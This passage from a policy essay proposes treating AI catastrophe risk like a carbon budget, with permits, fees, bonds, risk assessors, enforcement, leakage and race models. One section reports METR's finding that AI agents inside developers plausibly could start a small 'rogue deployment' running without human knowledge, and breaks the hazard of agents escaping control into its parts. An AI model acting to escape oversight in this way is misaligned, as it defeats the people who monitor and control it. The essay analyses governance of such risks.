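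The usual reply is that the size of the budget sets the total risk, and trade only changes who creates it. Under grandfathering, A receives half the budget without paying, and it is hard to see why endangering people for free is better than paying to do so. In the comments, the proposal's author added that many people might each accept a one-in-1,000 risk to the world for a large enough personal gain, so someone has to limit the total risk. He thought any calculation would be better than treating the subject as taboo.

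Another commenter replied that calculated limits can make people reckless, because they trust the model and take risks it leaves out. His example was Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 despite hedging with Nobel-winning formulas. This is a better objection than outrage at the sale itself. A permit might look like proof of safety, and A's managers might feel they had paid for whatever happened next.

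The reply also assumes that the public accepted the total and that the buyer is as safe as its estimate suggests. Governments can't guarantee the second assumption, so holding a permit shouldn't exempt a developer from any other requirement. Governments could let developers trade only if they already had the minimum safeguards and stayed below the monthly ceiling.

### Charging for risk instead

Governments could also charge a fee for each unit of hazard and let developers decide how much to add. Selling permits at auction is similar, except that the government fixes the total hazard and the market sets the price.

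Suppose governments charge $1 billion for each 0.001 of hazard because they expect developers to stop at 0.105. If making models safer turns out to be twice as expensive, developers might pay the fee on a total of 0.20 instead, which means an 18% chance of catastrophe. With permits, the total would stay at 0.105 and their price would rise.

Economists usually prefer a fee when a small overshoot does little extra harm. This is true of hazard, because each additional 0.01 of hazard adds just under one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. But a fee can only keep a promised limit if governments know how much it costs developers to reduce hazard, and nobody knows this for AI.

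*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a fee that developers would pay the US government before each large training run, based on the computing power used and the estimated risk. The risk estimates would come from a yearly survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, which rewards honesty as long as most other respondents are honest.

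Developers would have a reason to understate their risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Developers could still agree to understate everyone's risk, but each would gain by breaking the agreement to raise its rivals' fees. The same incentive could lead them to exaggerate the danger of rivals' models, so Trout relies on independent experts to outnumber the developers. The fees would help pay for safety research, with the government adding more to projects that many developers support.

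The method could also supply estimates for a permit system. But the fee could not serve as insurance against an existential catastrophe because, as Trout acknowledges, even a government couldn't compensate anyone afterward. It would work only as a tax that discourages risk.

A fee that covered the full harm would be unaffordable. At the earlier valuation, a 10% chance of losing control costs Americans about $20 trillion, so the fee for A's present hazard of 0.5% a month would be about $1 trillion a month, more than any company earns in a year. Charging that much would amount to a ban, and charging much less would let developers impose risk without fully paying for it.

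In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which already insure against hurricanes and earthquakes. The bonds would put a price on the risk of smaller AI disasters. Investors would put money into a fund, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. An independent index of each developer's safety practices would help set the return, so safer developers would pay less.

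Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund a year and want a return of 10 to 14%. At that return, five companies each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. They note that if investors refused to buy the bonds, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers claim.

The $500 million could help cover the damage from a cyberattack on a power grid, but it is only about a 40,000th of the $20 trillion. A safer developer would save at most a few million dollars a year, while the largest AI companies already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. The bonds might never pay out after a permanent loss of control, so their price would mostly reflect the risk of disasters that people could recover from.

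## Measuring use, and dealing with overspending and outsiders

Permits, fees and bonds all require an estimate of how much hazard each developer adds. Carbon regulators have an easier job, because they can calculate a company's CO2 emissions from the fuel it burns.

### Counting carbon

Most power stations calculate their emissions with

CO2 = fuel burned × energy per tonne of fuel × CO2 per unit of energy

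Burning a million tonnes of hard coal emits about 2.4 million tonnes of CO2, at 25 gigajoules per tonne of coal and 95 kilograms of CO2 per gigajoule. This calculation is reliable because nearly all the carbon in coal turns into CO2, and because a company that burns coal has invoices for it. In the European emissions trading system, each company reports its emissions once a year, and an accredited outside verifier checks the figures.

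Governments compile national inventories similarly, and foreign experts review them under the UN climate convention. Reviewers can compare an inventory with trade records, since the fuel a country burns should equal what it produces and imports, minus what it exports or stores. Satellites and air samples provide another check, but they aren't yet precise enough to determine most countries' totals.

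Estimates of the world's fossil CO2 emissions are uncertain by about 5%, and estimates for individual countries can be less accurate. In 2015, China's statisticians raised their figures for coal use in some earlier years by as much as 17%.

### Estimating hazard from inside a company

Invoices do not show how much risk an AI developer has added, so the AI Futures Project would rely on several outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk that the company will cause over a specific future period, because a single failure could be irreversible. The government would average the estimates, and each assessor's weight would be the same for every company, so the government could not favour one company by relying mainly on the most lenient assessor.

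The proposal doesn't specify whether to average probabilities or hazards. Suppose two equally credible assessors put A's chance of causing a catastrophe over some period at 5% and 75%. The average probability is 40%, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Converting each estimate to a hazard before averaging gives 0.72. Averaging hazards overstates an uncertain risk, as before. The regulator has to choose the method before anyone knows whom it will help.

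Governments could also use the median, which one extreme estimate can't move. If four assessors estimate A's hazard at 0.5% a month and a fifth says 5%, the average is 1.4% and the median is 0.5%. Using the median protects A if the fifth assessor is biased, but it also discards the warning if the fifth assessor is the only one who noticed a real danger.

AI Futures Project has serious doubts about its own proposal. It needs competent assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies and whom the government trusts. Because the estimates rest on judgement, a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes, and nobody could prove that an assessor was biased. A limit on computing power would apply to every company equally, so corruption would be easier to spot. The group still regards risk assessment as the best system if governments run it well, but thinks a bad version could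 replace simpler rules that are harder to game.

### What outside reviewers have reported so far

The nearest thing to such an assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures. It expected them to become substantially more capable of doing so within months.

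An assessor who needs a number could multiply the three parts. For example, if there were a 2% chance a month that agents attempt to escape control, a 50% chance that they are able to, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail, the hazard would be 0.1% a month. These figures are invented, but if the true value of each were twice as high, the hazard would be 0.8% a month, so modest errors in the parts become a large error in the result.

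METR published no such numbers, and AI Futures Project notes that its own proposal couldn't work without them. METR also says that any company could have left without the public knowing, and that companies could remove unpublished information about themselves. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Assessors for a shared budget would have to make those comparisons, because underestimating one company's risk would let that company take more than its share.

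More recent reviews cover a single company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. On the IPCC's scale for climate risks, "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%, and 10% would be the entire invented budget.

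Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had access only to the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut passages from it, but it made no cuts and their conclusions didn't change.

METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about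 twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give, and METR's own researchers disagreed on some points.

An assessor could use the figure for the pace of research to estimate step hazard. But even the 11 weeks inside a company that produced this figure yielded only a one-word description of the risk.

### How far apart the estimates are

Public estimates of AI risk differ far more than estimates of coal use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) collects several. The researchers' survey medians are at the low end, at 5 to 10%. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, gives 75% for very fast progress with almost no safety effort, the same figure as the AI Futures Project's scenario. In September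 2026, a researcher at one of the companies concerned put the chance at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate for the whole century includes futures in which governments slow AI down, while the 75% estimate applies only if they don't. Some estimates cover human extinction and others cover loss of control. An assessor would therefore first need to have everyone estimate the same event over the same months.

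The table shows what would happen if the differences remained. It treats each figure as an estimate of the total risk from the four developers over the five years, with A causing half of the hazard.

| Estimated risk if nothing changes | Cumulative hazard | A's half | A's use compared with its share of 0.053 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.026 | Half |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.053 | Equal |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.144 | 2.7 times |
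| 75% | 1.386 | 0.693 | 13 times |

A's share under grandfathering is the same in every row, because it depends only on how A compares with the others. But under the first estimate A could double its hazard, while under the last it would have to cut it by 92%. Moving from grandfathering to equal shares only halves A's allowance, so A could gain more from lobbying over the choice of assessors than over the sharing rule.

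### Measuring something else

AI Futures Project suggests simpler limits that governments could use before reliable risk assessments exist. Each company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety portion, with a few exceptions. A company that used that portion to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

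A company could get around these limits by serving an outside firm that uses the model to generate training data and then sends the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. A different rule would let companies use AI in their research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. This rule would have the most effect when progress is fastest, but auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as research.

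Computing power says little about risk by itself, as the trading examples showed. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to improve on it with a risk weight that, like Christoph's multipliers, follows bank capital rules:

risk-weighted compute = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the autonomy of the AI system that can act most freely and the reach of the system that the most users and other software depend on. A model that took 100 units of computing power to train, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40. A model that its developer kept completely isolated would score almost nothing, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for the most capable models. Developers with higher scores would have to do more testing, submit to more audits or release their models more slowly.

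Mehta also counts the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave. An hour with full access to the model's internal workings counts as 1, and an hour with only the public version counts as 0.2. Mehta presents these weights as placeholders.

Neither measure can serve as the unit of a cumulative budget. Autonomy and reach are relative to the leading system, so if a rival built a model with twice the autonomy, the score of every existing model would halve, even though each would be as dangerous as before. A tonne of CO2, by contrast, is the same amount after a bigger power station opens. The scores also can't be converted to a probability of catastrophe, so a government couldn't tell which total corresponded to 10%. They are more useful for deciding which developers assessors should examine first.

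### When a party uses too much

In the European carbon market, a company that surrenders too few permits pays a fine of €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the permits. Treaties between governments have been much weaker. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its limit had to subtract the excess plus 30% from its limit for the next period, and it lost the right to sell permits in the meantime.

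Canada had promised that its average emissions in 2008–2012 would be 6% below their 1990 level. In 2009 they were about 17% above it. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it was leaving the treaty. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the period ended, so it never faced the penalty.

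The Paris Agreement has no such penalty. Its compliance committee can offer help to a government that misses its own target but can't punish it. The total emissions allowed under the pledges far exceed the budget for 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if governments met all their pledges.

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, resemble Paris pledges. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way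 to measure them. Several companies judge their risk relative to their competitors', which could let all of them lower their standards together.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the earlier trading example, developers could afford to pay billions of dollars for each 0.001 of hazard, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect them. A company can also reduce its chance of a fine by promising less in its framework.

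If A causes an irreversible loss of control, there may be no court left to collect even a larger fine, and A's owners will already have lost everything a fine could take. Penalties can therefore deter only violations that people survive, such as hiding a test result or starting a training run without permission.

Governments would therefore have to enforce an AI risk budget before developers use it. European companies hand in permits for a year's carbon emissions months after the year ends, but an AI developer would have to hand in hazard permits before each training run or release. Suppose C has 0.016 and wants to train a model. Assessors estimate that training will add 0.010 and that running the model for the remaining four years will add 0.005. C can start, with 0.001 to spare. If the assessors double their estimate for training when it is halfway done, C has used 0.010, and the second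 half would bring the total to 0.020. C would have to stop until it made the run safer or bought permits for the difference.

The developer also needs a clear instruction for when its share runs out. AI Futures Project proposes that a government could pause progress by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. The same order could apply to a single developer that had used up its share, which would keep earning money but couldn't train anything new. Since existing models carry state hazard, each developer would have to reserve enough permits to run them, or switch them off.

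Kyoto's rule could handle small overspending among developers that remain in the scheme. If A used 0.021 in the first year instead of the planned 0.0105, it would lose 0.0137 from its budget for the following four years, leaving about 0.007 a year, a third less than planned. But A might leave the scheme, as Canada left Kyoto. A government can prevent a company on its territory from leaving. To deter a country from leaving, the other parties would need something to withhold from it, such as access to advanced chips.

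### Rivals outside the scheme

If one country makes its steelworks pay for CO2, some production may move to a country that doesn't. Economists call this carbon leakage, and in their models it often offsets 5 to 25% of the first country's emissions cut. The European Union has responded with a charge on imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Since January 2026, importers have had to account for the CO2 emitted in making these goods, at a price linked to that of European permits. If a foreign producer doesn't supply verified emissions figures, the importer uses default values.

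Governments could charge for foreign AI services in the same way, and assign a high default hazard to any developer that refused to admit assessors. That would give companies that sell abroad a reason to cooperate. It would have little effect on military projects, which have no foreign customers, or on models that anyone can download for free. The charge would improve safety only if the outsider responded by reducing its hazard.

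An outsider's hazard can grow or shrink when the members slow down. Suppose the four developers keep to their 0.105 and an outsider, F, adds 0.1% a month, or 0.06 over the five years. This raises the total chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. If customers and researchers move to F and double its hazard, the chance rises to 20%. If F relied on copying the members and its hazard halves when they slow down, the chance falls to 13%.

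AI Futures Project thinks the last case may describe China. It estimates that Chinese companies are only four to eight months behind American ones but would need a full year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. The group also argues that slowing down while improving security could lengthen the American lead, because a stolen model would give China the same capabilities at once. Leakage could then be negative, at least for a while. The argument is weaker for an outsider that does its own research, and it would become weaker for China once it had caught up.

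### Why developers race

A rival can also be a competitor in the same country. Gan models three developers that compete to be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, using the same hazard formula as in the learn-first policy. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its models more capable, and then keeps to it. Safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any of the three ends the business of all of them. Each developer tries to maximise

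value = chance that no catastrophe happens × discount for delay × (own business + prize × chance of winning it)

where the prize is the extra profit from commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan's model depends on how much another month's delay by all three developers would have to cut cumulative hazard before a developer would wait. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would wait whenever another month cut the hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing developer requires a cut of 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 is the same discount rate, 0.005 arises because each developer ignores the losses that a catastrophe would cause the other two, and 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize.

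| Who slows down | Computing power for capability research | Months to reach top-expert AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One developer only | 0.06% (its rivals use 35%) | 69 (about 20 for its rivals) | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If one developer slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls just over a quarter as far as it would if all three slowed. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again. With four developers racing, as in the invented example, the research share rises to 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%.

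The 6% is a cumulative hazard of about 0.06, which fits within the invented budget of 0.105. The 47% is a cumulative hazard of about 0.63, six times the budget. Keeping ahead of an outsider that needs only a year to catch up would therefore lose most of the benefit of the common rule.

### How much the race model can support

As with the learn-first policy, Gan fitted the model to AI Futures Project's scenario, not to data. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strongly they must want the prize to do so. The importance of the prize therefore largely follows from this assumption. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the model cannot produce the assumed 50% at any strength of competition.

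If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting risk is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the race at the assumed speed, because developers would go faster than that even without a prize. Median estimates from surveys of researchers fall in this range, but Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates.

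The benefit of delay depends entirely on safety research continuing to work. If it stopped working, developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule. Like the learn-first policy, the 69-month figure assumes steady growth in computing power. Computing power would have to reach almost 3,000 times its starting level while companies release improvements much more slowly. The developers' calculations leave out customers' payments.

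Gan finds that the race would also end if every developer published its research findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its work added. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish.

Developers in Gan's model can't respond to each other during the race, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any time. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate, and both firms' profits end if disaster strikes. The firms race if the hazard is low and hold back out of self-interest, with no government involved, if it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

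Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Assessors would therefore be useful even without a budget. If they could confirm to B that A hasn't raced ahead internally, B would have less reason to race. But if they reported that the hazard was low, both firms would have more reason to race.

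### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up a team to check that its internal controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or how much risk they may add.

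Gan applies the race model to the accord and finds that it wouldn't slow any company down, because each would still gain as much from being first. Audits could still reduce the risk if they led companies to do more safety research. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Racing companies would respond to the lower danger by raising their capability research from 50% to 75% of computing power. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan doesn't model the monitoring itself, so the calculation doesn't include catastrophes that auditors would prevent by finding faults in time.

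The government and the companies have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. None of these commitments includes a limit on speed or risk.

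As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a numerical cap on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and they can comply by following a code of practice that asks for a safety framework. California's law also relies on companies' own frameworks. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its framework, but neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe that the company must stay under.
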